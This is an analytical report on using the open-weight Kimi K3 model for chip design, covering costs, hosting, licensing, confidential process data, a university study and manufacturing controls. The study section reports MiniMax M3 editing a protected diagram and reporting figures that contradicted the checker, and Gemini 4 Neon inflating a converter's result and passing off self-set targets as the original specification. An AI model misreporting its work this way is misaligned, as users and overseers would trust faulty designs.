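Paying by the token is far cheaper. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens that K3 writes, $3 per million tokens of new input, and $0.30 per million tokens of input still cached from recent requests. At 32.9 tokens a second, one agent writing non-stop for 48 hours would produce 5.7 million tokens, for $85. Moonshot has not said how much text the chip run used, so the input cost has to be guessed. If the agent called the model 1,000 times with 200,000 tokens of earlier text each time, and 90% of that text came from the cache, the input would add $114. Moonshot says its cache rate in coding work is above 90%.

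| Way to run K3 for 48 hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| 64 B300s | $33,300 |
| 64 H100s | $9,100 |
| 32 H100s | $4,500 |
| 8 B300s | $4,200 |
| One agent through Moonshot's API | $200 |

The last figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, and a run with many agents in parallel would cost more. But it is consistent with the $55 that the imec researchers spent on K3 for their whole RSA campaign.

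Hosting companies can charge so little because they share each server among many customers. Accelerators serving a single user spend most of their time moving weights to produce each token, and the same transfers could serve dozens of people. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) measured 6,083 input and output tokens a second from each B300, while every user still received 50 a second. At $10.85 an hour per B300, that comes to about 50 cents per million tokens.

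A large design team could share a server in the same way. By these figures, eight B300s cost less than the API once about 20 agents are working around the clock, well below the limit of 101 requests. A company with that much work might run its own copy just to save money. For an individual engineer, the only good reasons to do so are to keep the data private or to change the model.

Self-hosting also takes skill. vLLM's first K3 release worked only as a ready-made software package because it depended on several unfinished components. In its guide, SGLang marks all but two of its many configurations as awaiting final checks, and warns users to measure the model's accuracy before relying on any configuration.

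### Compressed and smaller models

Quantisation, the usual way to fit a model on less hardware, rounds each weight so that it takes fewer bits. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM* gives the size of K2.6, K3's predecessor, as about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and 594 gigabytes at 4 bits, small enough for one server with eight H200s.

Moonshot has already taken most of this gain with K3. It rounded the weights to 4 bits during the later stages of training, so the model learned to work with the rounding. Rounding to 2 bits would leave each weight only four possible values, and the file would still be about 700 gigabytes.

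Such compression would probably hurt long engineering runs most. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the run. With a 0.1% chance of such a mistake at each step, the agent finishes 37% of the time. If compression doubles that chance to 0.2%, it finishes 14% of the time, yet the difference would hardly show on a benchmark of short questions. Real agents catch many of their mistakes with simulators and layout checks, so the actual loss should be smaller. Measuring it would require tests on complete design tasks.

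The alternative is a model that was small from the start, such as Micius-Flash, which has weaker knowledge of semiconductors. Choosing a smaller or lower-priced model also reduces the cost of using a host. Fortune (2026) gives a price of $0.87 per million output tokens for DeepSeek V4, compared with $15 for K3 and $50 for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable.

Small models also matter for control, because every control point that depends on large computers misses the people who run them. Someone who runs a 27-billion-parameter model on a gaming card has no hosting company, rental contract or unusual electricity bill.

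### What hosting companies know about their customers

Users can run K3 through two kinds of company. A model host runs the model and charges by the token. It receives every prompt and answer, so it can filter requests, keep records and close accounts. A company that rents out accelerators charges by the hour, and the customer installs the model. This company knows who pays, which machines they use and for how long, but it doesn't normally look at what they run.

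Both kinds of company usually ask a small customer only for an email address, a working payment card and a click to accept the terms. These checks mainly protect the company from fraud and unpaid bills. American and European companies must also refuse people and firms under sanctions, which in practice means comparing names with a list. Big orders get more attention because they involve contracts and credit. Someone who wants 64 B300s, unlike someone buying $200 worth of tokens, will probably have to talk to a salesperson.

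The accelerator maker NVIDIA will require rental companies outside the United States to verify the location of their accelerators, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The purpose is to catch smuggled chips. NVIDIA has not given a start date. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to detect that a server has moved to another country. The checks do not show who rents the server or which model the renter runs.

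Hosting still gives outsiders some control over an open-weight model. A host has an address and a bank account, so a court or regulator can order it to hand over records or drop a customer. The host can also add filters that the downloaded model lacks and impose its own conditions. NVIDIA (2026), for example, offers a trial version of K3 under two sets of NVIDIA terms, in addition to Moonshot's licence.

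This control is only as strong as the least strict host, because a customer turned away by one company can take the same prompts to another. Moonshot can't prevent this by choosing its partners carefully. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by the small hosting company Umans, describes how the company served the model on release day from the public download, with no advance briefing from Moonshot and no payments in either direction.

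Filters would also work poorly for engineering. A request for help with a chemical weapon is often recognisable from its wording, but the hardware code for a fast multiplier looks the same whether it is for a hearing aid or a missile. A host that wanted to restrict chip design would therefore have to know who its customers are.

However, chip designers bound by confidentiality agreements, as Yoshioka's team was, have a reason to avoid a host that can read everything. The users with the most advanced process data are therefore among the most likely to run their own copy.

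### The Kimi K3 licence

NVIDIA's page for K3 lists its licence as "Modified MIT License", but the document that Moonshot AI published with the weights is titled "Kimi K3 License". NVIDIA's label fits the earlier Kimi K2. The standard MIT licence is short and very permissive, and lets people do almost anything with a program as long as they keep the copyright notice. K3's licence borrows much of the MIT wording, but Willison noticed that it is no longer described as a modified MIT licence and that it goes further than K2's.

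K3's licence gives anyone the right, free of charge, to use, copy, modify, fine-tune, share and sell the model. Two conditions apply to larger businesses. One covers companies that give others direct access to a language model, for example through an API, which the licence calls "Model as a Service". The other is a rule about displaying K3's name.

| User | What the licence requires |
|---|---|
| Individual, university or ordinary company | Keep the copyright notice on copies, obey the law |
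| Model host whose corporate group earns up to $20 million in 12 months | The same |
| Model host whose group earns more than that | Also a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use |
| Company that uses K3 for a product with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Also display "Kimi K3" prominently in the product's user interface |
| Company of any size using K3 only internally | No agreement or display |
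| Customer of Moonshot or one of its certified hosts | No agreement or display |

The $20 million threshold counts all the revenue of the host and its affiliates, not just what they earn from K3. Interconnected, a technology blog, calls it "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Companies that only pass requests on to other hosts are exempt, and so are companies that build K3 into a specific feature of their own product.

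The licence's definition of "internal use" is difficult for chip designers because it covers only uses that keep the model, its capabilities and its outputs away from third parties. Amazon, for example, sells access to language models and also designs its own processors. If it used K3 to design a processor and sent the layout file to an outside factory, it would, on a literal reading, be giving K3's output to a third party and would need Moonshot's agreement. A chip company of any size that doesn't host models would not have this problem. It might have to display the name "Kimi K3" once the chip earned $20 million a month, but the licence doesn't say where to display it on a product with no user interface, such as a chip.

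Users also take on all the risk of using K3. Moonshot disclaims any warranty for the model and its outputs, including any promise that they don't infringe other people's rights. If K3 reproduces a patented circuit or makes a mistake in a battery charger design, the licence leaves the user with no claim against Moonshot.

Kimi K2's licence, from July 2025, has the same display rule but no separate condition for hosts. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no revenue limits. Meta's 2025 licence for Llama 4 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, and an accompanying policy bans a list of uses, including military ones. The K3 licence has no such list and limits the purpose of use only by requiring users to comply with applicable laws, so designing a chip for a weapon breaches it only where the law already forbids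 the work.

### What a licence can enforce

The K3 licence is a real constraint on large companies. A cloud platform advertises the models it sells, so Moonshot can find a breach on a public web page, and the platform has money to lose in court. Lawyers still dispute whether copyright protects model weights at all, but few large firms would want to build a business that depends on winning that argument.

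Moonshot asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for as much as 30% of their revenue from K3 services, according to Channel Insider's *Moonshot AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*, which draws on Reuters. They had not reached an agreement at that point. Smaller deals already exist. Outlook Business reports that the Chinese IT company Chinasoft International announced a revenue-sharing agreement in July. Without the hosting condition, these companies could have used the model without paying.

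Moonshot cannot observe an anonymous user who downloads K3, or copies it from a friend's drive, and runs it on private or rented machines. The files keep working even if the user breaks the licence. If Moonshot found out about a harmful project, it could only sue, which requires a name and a court with authority over that person, or complain to any company renting out the machines.

The licence therefore lets Moonshot collect payment from its largest competitors in hosting. It adds almost no protection against misuse beyond what the law already provides. In practice, private users of K3 are limited by the price of the hardware and the skill needed to run it.

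## Design software, confidential data and expertise: who can finish a design

Someone running Kimi K3 still needs EDA software to build and check a chip design, data about the factory's process, and the judgement to tell whether the checks cover everything that matters. Software companies sell the most capable tools, and factories decide who sees their data. Nobody controls access to judgement in the same way, but it takes years to acquire.

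### Open-source and commercial tools

Anyone can download LibreLane and its open-source tools and run as many copies as their computers can handle. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate commercial EDA software. Their contracts usually limit how many copies a customer can run at once, which matters more for agents than for people because an agent can start hundreds of simulations in a night. A vendor can also refuse to sell to a customer, and export controls sometimes require it to.

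Commercial tools cover newer processes and more kinds of analysis. Factories test particular software products against each new process and tell customers which ones they accept for sign-off. Yoshioka, whose larger circuits relied mainly on open-source tools, ran into two problems. The first involved a phase-locked loop, a circuit that generates a steady clock. Its designers care about jitter, the small random errors in the timing of the clock's ticks. The open-source simulator ngspice can't directly calculate how transistor noise causes jitter in a repeating circuit, so the specification had to prescribe an indirect method. This method combined the noise of each block in a mathematical model of the loop, then added the timing errors from a long simulation without noise. The second problem was the wiring error that made a failing converter appear to pass.

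An engineer who notices such gaps can work around them, but companies still hesitate to rely on open-source tools. TMTPost (钛媒体) interviewed a chip designer with almost ten years' experience for *想用AI造芯片？*, a November 2026 article about building chips with AI. The designer said that many AI demonstrations use open-source tools and stay out of production because the industry doesn't accept the results. The designer also thought that no company would yet spend several hundred million yuan manufacturing a chip that AI had designed from start to finish.

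K3 can use either kind of tool. At Yoshioka's university it ran commercial programs from the command line, so a company with licences can add the model to its existing workflow. Without licences, a user can still learn, do research and design simple chips for old processes.

### Why a factory's files cannot go to a cloud model

A rival factory could learn a good deal about a process from its PDK, so most factories release their PDKs only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. The best-known exceptions, such as SKY130 and GlobalFoundries' 180-nanometre GF180MCU, are for old processes. The most advanced chips use 3- and 2-nanometre processes.

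An agent makes it easy to break such an agreement by accident. Every rule file or simulator log it opens becomes part of the model's input, which goes to the provider if the model runs in the cloud. Even if the provider promises to delete the input and never train on it, the designer has still shown the files to a company that the factory hasn't approved. This is also true when another company hosts K3, so the designer has to download the weights and run the model inside their own network.

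The barrier is contractual, so factories could lift it. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, has let customers use its kits on approved cloud services since 2018. A developer of closed models could seek similar approval, or install its models in a customer's data centre and accept the risk that someone copies the weights. Either route means negotiating with factories or customers one by one, whereas a university that downloads K3 doesn't have to ask the developer for anything.

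Chip companies also guard their own past designs, which can be very useful to an agent. Yoshioka measured how much such a design helps, using a closed model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the open SKY130 kit. The task was to design an analogue-to-digital converter that turns a voltage into an 11-bit number 5.12 million times a second. One agent received a description of a converter that the university had designed for a 65-nanometre process. A script had removed the layout file and all process-specific numbers, but the description kept the circuit structure, relative transistor sizes, design notes and pictures of the floor plan. Two other agents worked without the description, and one of them had to follow a set procedure that began with simple functional models of every block.

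| | With the older design | With the set procedure | With the specification only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layout to pass DRC and LVS | 0.9 hours | 11.3 hours | 8.9 hours |
| Sign-off | 18.9 hours | 26.8 hours | Not reached |
| Area | 0.036 mm² | 0.055 mm² | 0.100 mm² |
| Help during the run | None | A helper agent | Four human hints and a helper agent |

The first row counts from the start of layout, the second from the start of the run. All three agents met the target at the circuit-diagram stage, so the older design helped mainly with the layout. One run per condition is too few for exact ratios, but the difference is large. An established chip company may have hundreds of old designs to give an agent, while a newcomer with the same model has none. If the company hosts the model itself, it might not need to remove confidential details from those designs, provided its agreements with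 the factories allow that use.

Some knowledge is even harder to share. A researcher at an AI company told TMTPost that much of what chip companies know is in engineers' heads and confidential documents, and that the only solution so far is to hire experts.

### Kimi K3 on a confidential process

To find out what a model can do behind a confidentiality agreement, Yoshioka ran two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3, on university servers. The models used commercial EDA tools and the PDK of a commercial 65-nanometre process, which the study does not identify. They had six tasks:

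| Task | Kimi K3 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|
| Draw the diagram of a five-transistor amplifier from a table of sizes | Pass | Pass |
| Find the voltage that sets its current to 20 microamps, then measure its gain, speed and stability | Pass | Pass |
| Lay out an inverter with non-standard transistor sizes | Pass | Fail |
| Repair an amplifier layout with four hidden DRC and LVS faults | Pass | Fail |
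| Design an amplifier from a specification that sets gain, speed, stability, current and offset | Pass | Fail |
| Debug a voltage regulator with three hidden defects, given only its symptoms | Fail | Fail |

Each task had a hard time limit and a fresh, isolated workspace, with checksums to reveal any change to protected files. A separate program then graded the work by simulating the submitted circuit again and running the layout checks itself, and every check had to pass. In the amplifier design task, it also compared the model's reported figures with its own. Yoshioka had tested the program on correct solutions, empty submissions and solutions with deliberate faults to make sure it could tell them apart.

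MiniMax M3 changed a circuit diagram that it had been told to leave alone, and in the amplifier task it reported performance figures that disagreed with the checker's. A user who relied on the model's own report would have accepted a bad amplifier.

K3 failed only on the regulator, which had trouble starting, oscillated under light loads, and let its output voltage sag at full load. The model had to find the causes, explain them correctly, and fix them with as few changes as possible. It ran out of time before fixing the circuit, so a longer limit might have changed the result.

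K3's five passes show that a designer can now get help with routine analogue work without sending confidential files to anyone. However, the tasks are small, and all are much simpler than the converters that Claude designed on SKY130. The confidentiality agreement also kept closed models out of the test, so the results don't show how far K3 is behind them on the same work.

### A converter that passed by mistake

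Closed models produced all the larger circuits in the study, using the open kit. Claude designed the 11-bit converters, GPT-6 a high-precision audio converter, GPT-6.1 Sol the phase-locked loop, and Gemini 4 Neon a microphone amplifier. Each reached sign-off as the study defines it, with a layout that passes DRC and LVS and meets its specification in a simulation that includes the wiring. The most instructive circuit is the 11-bit converter based on the older design, the one that wrongly passed at 66.99 decibels.

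This type of converter finds the bits one at a time by comparing the input voltage with the middle of the range, then with the middle of the half that contains the input, and so on. Groups of tiny capacitors generate the comparison voltages, and each group should contribute exactly twice as much to the voltage as the next. If the ratios are wrong, the converter gives wrong numbers for some input voltages.

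Engineers measure the accuracy as the ratio of the signal to all noise and distortion, in decibels (dB). A standard formula converts this to the number of bits that carry real information:

effective bits = (decibels − 1.76) ÷ 6.02

| Stage | Signal quality | Effective bits |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit diagram, before layout | 65.99 dB | 10.7 |
| Target after layout | 60 dB | 9.7 |
| First layout, as the agent reported it | 66.99 dB | 10.8 |
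| Same layout, with the wiring calculated correctly | 57.67 dB | 9.3 |
| Final layout | 63.71 dB | 10.3 |

An experienced designer might have immediately doubted the reported 66.99 dB, because it is a full decibel better than the result before layout, and real wiring nearly always makes an analogue circuit worse.

The error came from how the tools handled neighbouring wires. Two wires running side by side act as a weak capacitor, so a voltage step on one disturbs the other. While calculating the wires' resistance, the open-source layout program Magic had replaced the capacitance between wires with capacitance to ground, so the wires no longer disturbed each other in the simulation. Calculating resistance and capacitance separately restored the capacitance between wires, and the converter turned out to have more than eight times as much noise and distortion as the agent had reported.

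DRC and LVS could not have caught this, because neither check covers how strongly one wire disturbs another.

The agent then received a standard instruction to explain the loss with experiments that change one thing at a time. It removed wiring effects from the simulation one type at a time and found that only one mattered, the coupling between the capacitors' switching wires and their shared plate. The smaller groups of capacitors were scattered across the array, so they needed longer wires and picked up more coupling per capacitor than the largest group. This upset the two-to-one ratios. The agent confirmed the explanation with a small Python model of the converter, then moved the smaller groups towards the centre and placed the largest group around them. Signal quality rose to 63.6 dB and was slightly higher by sign-off.

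Yoshioka reports other false passes. One logic block passed LVS although some of its wires were unconnected. In the run that started from the specification alone, the helper agent claimed 61.8 dB after using the converter's output to adjust the weight of each bit. A real chip would need calibration to do that, and this one had none. That run ended at 59.90 dB, just short of the target.

Gemini 4 Neon made a similar adjustment when it reported the performance of a 13-bit converter it had designed without supervision. The unadjusted result was 67.25 dB, but it reported 70.60 dB. It also listed targets it had set afterwards as if they had been in the original specification.

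In the supervised runs, a second AI agent caught the errors because it had instructions not to accept reported results. It reran DRC and LVS and recalculated the main figures from the simulator's raw output.

Even the corrected 11-bit converter might not work if it were manufactured. Its simulation leaves out electrical noise, random differences between transistors that should be identical, and interference through the power supply and the silicon itself. The design also lacks the pads that would connect it to circuits outside the chip, and the pads' protection against static electricity.

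### Can a novice do an expert's work?

In the argument that agents let novices design chips, the model supplies the technical knowledge, the tools find the mistakes, and the user only has to describe the chip. The AI researcher in TMTPost's article goes further, arguing that a large chip needs hundreds or thousands of people because each person can keep only a small part of the project in mind, and that a capable enough model would not have that limit. The researcher expects that over the next five to ten years, models will first save engineers perhaps 30% of their work, then design simple chips alone, and eventually improve advanced chips and AI together.

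Some of Yoshioka's results support this. Gemini designed the 13-bit converter from two prompts of about a sentence each, taking 2.4 hours for the circuit diagram and 28.6 minutes for the layout. Claude needed no human help during the run that produced its converter based on the older design. In simulation, that converter uses 48 femtojoules per conversion step, compared with 85 and 109 for two human designs on the same process. The comparison is rough because the circuits and simulations differ.

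But before the run started, a human designer had written a layout guideline for all three 11-bit converters, instructing the agents to equalise the wiring of the capacitors. Claude's first layout failed to do so, and the agent found the problem only after the simulation had been corrected and a checkpoint had prompted it to investigate. A novice who gave the agent the same advice but did not know how to test whether it had been followed could easily have accepted the faulty converter.

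The study rates how well different tasks suit agents:

| Rating | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Very good | Adapting an existing design |
| Good | Designing a circuit diagram from a specification; laying out blocks that pass DRC and LVS; high-precision converters and clock circuits, with a prescribed way to evaluate noise |
| Promising | Dividing a layout among several agents |
| Fair | Planning a layout and its area from scratch; finding and fixing losses caused by wiring |
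| Poor to fair | Checking their own work |
| Poor | Debugging from symptoms (open-weight models only); knowing when to stop |

These are one researcher's ratings, and many rest on a few runs, but the pattern is unfavourable for novices. Agents do best when they have an old design to adapt, which a novice is unlikely to own. They are also unreliable at checking their own work, and a novice can't check it for them.

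Experts can, however, write down part of what they know. The supervisor that caught the false passes was an AI agent following a fixed procedure, and Yoshioka published the exact text of its main instructions. Under one of them, the design agent has to list anything that could make the chip fail despite passing DRC and LVS, and then check each item. Novices can copy these instructions for free, and should get much better results on familiar circuits, where experts already know the usual faults. An unfamiliar circuit may fail in ways that nobody has written a test for. The designer who spoke to TMTPost argues more broadly that code is the easy part of chip design, and that the hard part is balancing power, speed and area in a physical object.

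Yoshioka concludes that this is a golden age for designers who know what to verify, and for everyone else an era of "mass-producing non-working chips at high speed". The evidence so far supports this, as K3 can make a competent designer much more productive, but a novice using it gets designs of unknown quality. The skill of checking designs may also be hard to pass on, because engineers who never draw a layout by hand may not learn to recognise a bad one. Psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned in 1983 that automation leaves people with the hardest problems while taking away the everyday practice that would prepare them.

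### How the EDA companies responded

Investors initially saw Kimi K3's chip, designed with free tools, as a threat to companies that sell EDA software. The day after Moonshot announced the model, Synopsys shares fell by more than 12% before closing about 8% down, and Cadence's fell 7.85%, according to the Yicai article *大模型涉足半导体设计，EDA会“颤抖”吗？* (宁, 2026). Just over a month later, OpenAI published the first measurements from Jalapeño, an AI chip developed with Broadcom, and Synopsys and Cadence shares rose. OpenAI's models had sped up verification and reduced the area of one type of multiplier by up to 56%, but commercial EDA software still handled the physical checks and sign-off.

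Cadence describes chip design as a three-layer cake, with computing power and data at the bottom, simulation and sign-off programs based on mathematics and physics in the middle, and AI agents on top. Speaking for the company at a conference in August, Cadence executive Chin-Chi Teng argued that even a very strong model cannot make up for weak tools in the middle layer.

Cadence benefits if customers believe this, but the false 66.99 dB figure is a good example of what Teng means. The open-source extraction gave Claude the wrong numbers, and Claude could find and repair the coupling problem once it had the right ones. Better free tools would weaken Teng's argument, and coding agents may well help to write them.

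Cadence's sales show no damage so far. EconoTimes' *Cadence Raises 2026 Revenue-Growth Outlook to 21% After Revenue Rises 22%* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $1.633 billion and a record order backlog of $8.2 billion. This is weak evidence, because EDA contracts often run for several years and few customers could have left within three months of K3's release. The companies' pricing may change sooner. Teng told Ning that Cadence's management was discussing replacing per-tool licences with fees based on tokens or on the productivity its agents add.

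Cadence also builds on open-weight models. In February, Benson (2026) reported in *Cadence Unwraps Agentic AI Super Agent for Chip Design and Verification* that the company's ChipStack agent, which writes and tests hardware code, can use cloud models or run on a customer's premises with NVIDIA's Llama Nemotron. NVIDIA made that model by further training Meta's open-weight Llama.

In October Cadence announced Maestro, a group of models trained for chip and system design. An agent breaks a design goal into tasks and gives each one to a Maestro model, a leading closed model or an open-weight model, according to the company's announcement (Design & Reuse, *Cadence Introduces Maestro, a Domain-Specialized AI Model Portfolio*). Cadence's engineering software checks the results, which then serve as feedback for further training. Hsiao (2026), in *Cadence bets on its own chip design AI models*, relays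 a Tom's Hardware report that Cadence built Maestro from an open-source model it declined to name. Nemotron is a plausible candidate because Cadence includes it in the portfolio.

Cadence advertises that Maestro's results are up to 30% better than those of a general-purpose model, using as little as a fifth of the tokens. Tom's Hardware reported that the comparison is with the model Maestro started from. If so, the figures measure the benefit of Cadence's training but don't show whether Maestro is better than K3 or the leading closed models.

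Synopsys chose a closed partner, OpenAI, and in September announced a multi-year agreement to develop GPT-Synopsys, a model for chip design (Synopsys, 2026). EconoTimes' *Cadence Introduces Maestro Chip-Design AI With On-Premises Option* (2026) reports that GPT-Synopsys will run on OpenAI-hosted infrastructure, while Cadence's customers can keep the agents, models and EDA tools all on their own machines and train the models further on their own designs. Cadence's approach is clearly better for work under strict confidentiality agreements, unless factories approve OpenAI's service.

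Publishing weights therefore helps the established EDA companies as well as their possible challengers. Cadence can start from a model that someone else paid to train, then add feedback from software that its competitors don't have. Its customers can keep their files in-house, but they still need a contract with Cadence.

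## Manufacturing: who can turn a design into a product

A layout file that passes every check still has to be turned into a physical chip. A mask shop makes the masks, which the factory uses to build transistors and wiring on a silicon wafer. Someone then saws the wafer into separate chips, called dies, mounts them in packages or on circuit boards, and tests them. The customer pays for nearly all of this before finding out whether the design works.

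### Masks, shared runs and prices

Masks are a large part of the cost of a first chip. In 2025 the manufacturer Tower Semiconductor quoted the University of Central Florida $8,584 for one replacement mask, according to a purchasing document (UCF, 2025), and a full set contains dozens. An older estimate in SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side of the Semiconductor* puts a set at hundreds of thousands of dollars for processes from 90 to 45 nanometres, more than $1 million at 28, more than $10 million at 7, and around $40 million at 3. A $10 million set adds $1 to the cost of each chip if the company makes ten million, and $10,000 if it makes a thousand.

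Small customers avoid most of this cost through multi-project runs, in which the factory puts many customers' designs on the same masks and charges each customer by area. Europractice, a European service that books places on such runs, publishes its 2026 prices, and wafer.space's *GF180MCU Run 3* gives prices for GlobalFoundries' open 180-nanometre process.

| Process | Seller | Smallest order | Standard price |
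|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries 180 nm, open PDK | wafer.space | 4.9 mm² | $3,000 |
| GlobalFoundries 180 nm, open PDK | Europractice | 6 mm² | €5,478 |
| TSMC 16 nm | Europractice | 1 mm² | €30,592 |
| GlobalFoundries 12 nm | Europractice | 4 mm² | €110,000 |

Universities pay less through Europractice's *TSMC University FinFET Program*, which offers 1 mm² at 16 nanometres for €16,850 and 2 mm² at 7 nanometres for €49,050. Even with that discount, a square millimetre at 7 nanometres costs about 27 times as much as one at 180 nanometres, although it holds far more transistors.

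Kimi K3's chip falls between these extremes. By simple scaling, it would take up 64 mm² at 180 nanometres, three times the area of wafer.space's largest slot. If an engineer rebuilt it for TSMC's 40-nanometre process and kept it to 4 mm², a place on a shared manufacturing run would cost about €28,000 at Europractice's standard price. That is more than a hundred times the estimated cost of using K3 for the 48-hour run.

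Hobbyists can share a single slot through Tiny Tapeout, which combines hundreds of small designs on one chip. In 2025, it charged €175 for a tile, a test board and shipping on one of its runs.

Almost no one can produce chips commercially on the newest processes. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* cites an estimate of $725 million to develop a 2-nanometre chip, though it says the figure probably covers a whole family of chips. In *Foundryecosystem Report*, Lapedus describes acute shortages of 3-nanometre capacity, so even companies with enough money may be unable to get their chips made.

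### Waiting for the chips

Shared runs have fixed deadlines. Europractice lists only two runs in 2026 for TSMC's 7-nanometre process, and warns that several TSMC runs are so full that it may have to start waiting lists. GlobalFoundries customers have to pay a cancellation fee if they can't deliver a layout free of design-rule violations by the deadline.

The customer then waits months for the chips. Tiny Tapeout's calendar lists a 180-nanometre run that closes on 7 December 2026, with chips due in May 2027. Chips from its May 2026 SKY130 runs are due in February 2027. The wait can be much longer. One run closed in September 2024 and shipped in December 2025, and the manufacturing partner, Efabless, shut down in the meantime.

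Agents' main advantage in chip design is quick feedback from the tools. They lose it in manufacturing, because a factory returns results only once or twice a year. A model that designs chips ten times faster doesn't shorten that wait, so careful checking before submission becomes even more valuable.

The dies usually arrive bare, though wafer.space will mount 1,000 of them on small circuit boards for an extra $1,500. The factory can check that its process ran correctly, but it doesn't know what the circuit is supposed to do, so the customer has to write the tests and find the instruments to run them.

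### The AI Hardware Design League

*From Prompts to Silicon* (Mirfasihi, Dharavath and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Hardware Design League, a University of Arizona student competition that has tested how far beginners get along this route. In the 2026 season, 604 students in 108 teams extended a small RISC-V processor. They had to generate the hardware code by prompting a language model of their choice, submit their prompts and document any manual corrections. About 69% had never used Verilog.

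The season had four phases of about a month each: working code, better speed and area, security, and physical layout. Teams that failed a phase dropped out, and 22 finished. Open-source tools checked the designs, and mentors helped the students.

The two division winners went on to final layout on the open SKY130 process. Both passed DRC and LVS with no violations, and the organisers sent them for fabrication through the company ChipFoundry.

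| Design | What it does | Logic cells | Core area | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPI controller | Exchanges data with other chips and checks each packet for errors | 2,392 | 0.037 mm² | 71 MHz |
| AES-128 accelerator | Encrypts data with a widely used standard | 6,492 | 0.149 mm² | 57 MHz |

Nobody had reported working chips from the 2026 season by early December. Mirfasihi and colleagues give power estimates from the layout software but no measurements from finished chips. The chips have probably not arrived yet, because the organisers announced the winners on 12 May and ChipFoundry's May run is not due back until February 2027. The study doesn't say which run carried the designs.

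The league is weak evidence that AI lets novices design chips. Students in a nanoelectronics research laboratory produced the encryption accelerator, according to San Francisco State University's *SFSU Student Team Earns Top Honors at AI-HDL* (2026). Mentors and professional engineers finalised the other nine designs in the same submission. The league also had no comparison group working without AI.

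For a rough comparison, Hochschule München's *Design Your Chip 2026* (2026) reports that 76 students in 15 groups worked full time for two weeks with open-source design tools. Fourteen groups produced a layout ready for fabrication, and five submitted theirs. The completion rates are not directly comparable, because these students had enrolled in a credited course, whereas anyone could register for the league. Still, full-time teaching seems to help beginners finish at least as much as access to a language model does.

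AI-written hardware code had already been made into a chip before the league began. Researchers at NYU Tandon had GPT-4 write the Verilog for a chip that won a fabrication prize in 2023. Factories can clearly make such designs, but it is not yet known how often the resulting chips work.

### How factories screen customers and designs

Screening gets stricter as the process gets more advanced. wafer.space accepts designs for its open 180-nanometre process through an automated system that checks for layout errors, and lets customers keep the designs secret. Europractice requires export-control information before the deadline on several of its runs. TSMC reviews each application for the university programme at 16 and 7 nanometres before the applicant receives a confidentiality agreement.

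Some factories also restrict what happens to the chips. Halfacree reports in *Tiny Tapeout Opens an IHP Shuttle for Your Open Source Chip Designs* that the German research institute IHP only lent contributors their chips, for two years by default. It prohibited commercial use and allowed shipping only to the EU and Switzerland.

Most of these checks concern the customer, because the design is hard to judge. A layout has millions of shapes, and working out a chip's purpose from them is slow specialist work. A factory can estimate the number of transistors much more easily, and the main US rule relies on that.

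The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, issued this rule in January 2025 to keep advanced chips from reaching China through intermediaries. It covers foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies, and the firms that package them. These companies must assume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or below is a data-centre AI chip, which needs an export licence for China and a number of other countries. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* (2025) sets out three ways to overcome the assumption in the original rule:

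- The designer has "approved" or "authorised" status and certifies that the chip's performance is below the controlled level. BIS lists the approved designers. Authorised designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain other countries, and agree to supply information that the foundry passes on to BIS.
- The foundry packages the chip outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, and certifies that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
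- A packaging company on a BIS list certifies the same.

From 2027, the transistor limit is higher for chips without high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI accelerators use. Judging by its cell count and memory, K3's chip would probably have about 30 million transistors, a thousandth of the 30 billion limit, while NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion. The rule is therefore aimed at large AI processors and does little to restrict a small chip, especially one made on an older process.

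The rule is still in force, and BIS has tightened it. Authorised designers were due to start losing that status unless they applied for approval by April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in effect since 19 November, then removed some of the ways to overcome the assumption for designers in countries that need a licence for advanced AI chips. The change affects designers without approved or authorised status, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Korean newspaper ETNews reports that it is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting advanced chips through shell companies in third countries.

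Shell companies are difficult for any such system to handle because the factory must rely partly on what the customer says about its ownership. Enforcement is also in question, and Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a member of the House of Representatives has called on the government to make chipmakers carry out the checks.

### Products that don't need a chip factory

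A designer can avoid the foundry by using a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a ready-made chip whose logic the user can reconfigure. *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* (Peddie, 2026) describes an AI accelerator that Architect Labs runs on an AMD FPGA. An AI system produced the accelerator's hardware code, tests and supporting software in under two weeks. An FPGA is usually slower and uses more power than a chip made for one job, but the user can correct a mistake the same day and never has to show the design to a manufacturer.

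Circuit boards are almost as easy to get, because many manufacturers accept files online and charge prices a hobbyist can afford. wafer.space cites pooled circuit-board services such as OSH Park as the model for its business.

A 3D printer that costs a few hundred dollars can turn a file into a plastic bracket overnight, and its owner needs nobody else's approval. In 2013 an American group published files for a plastic gun that people could print at home, and governments could not recall the copies. A general machine shop may refuse a suspicious job, but the customer can try another shop or buy their own machine.

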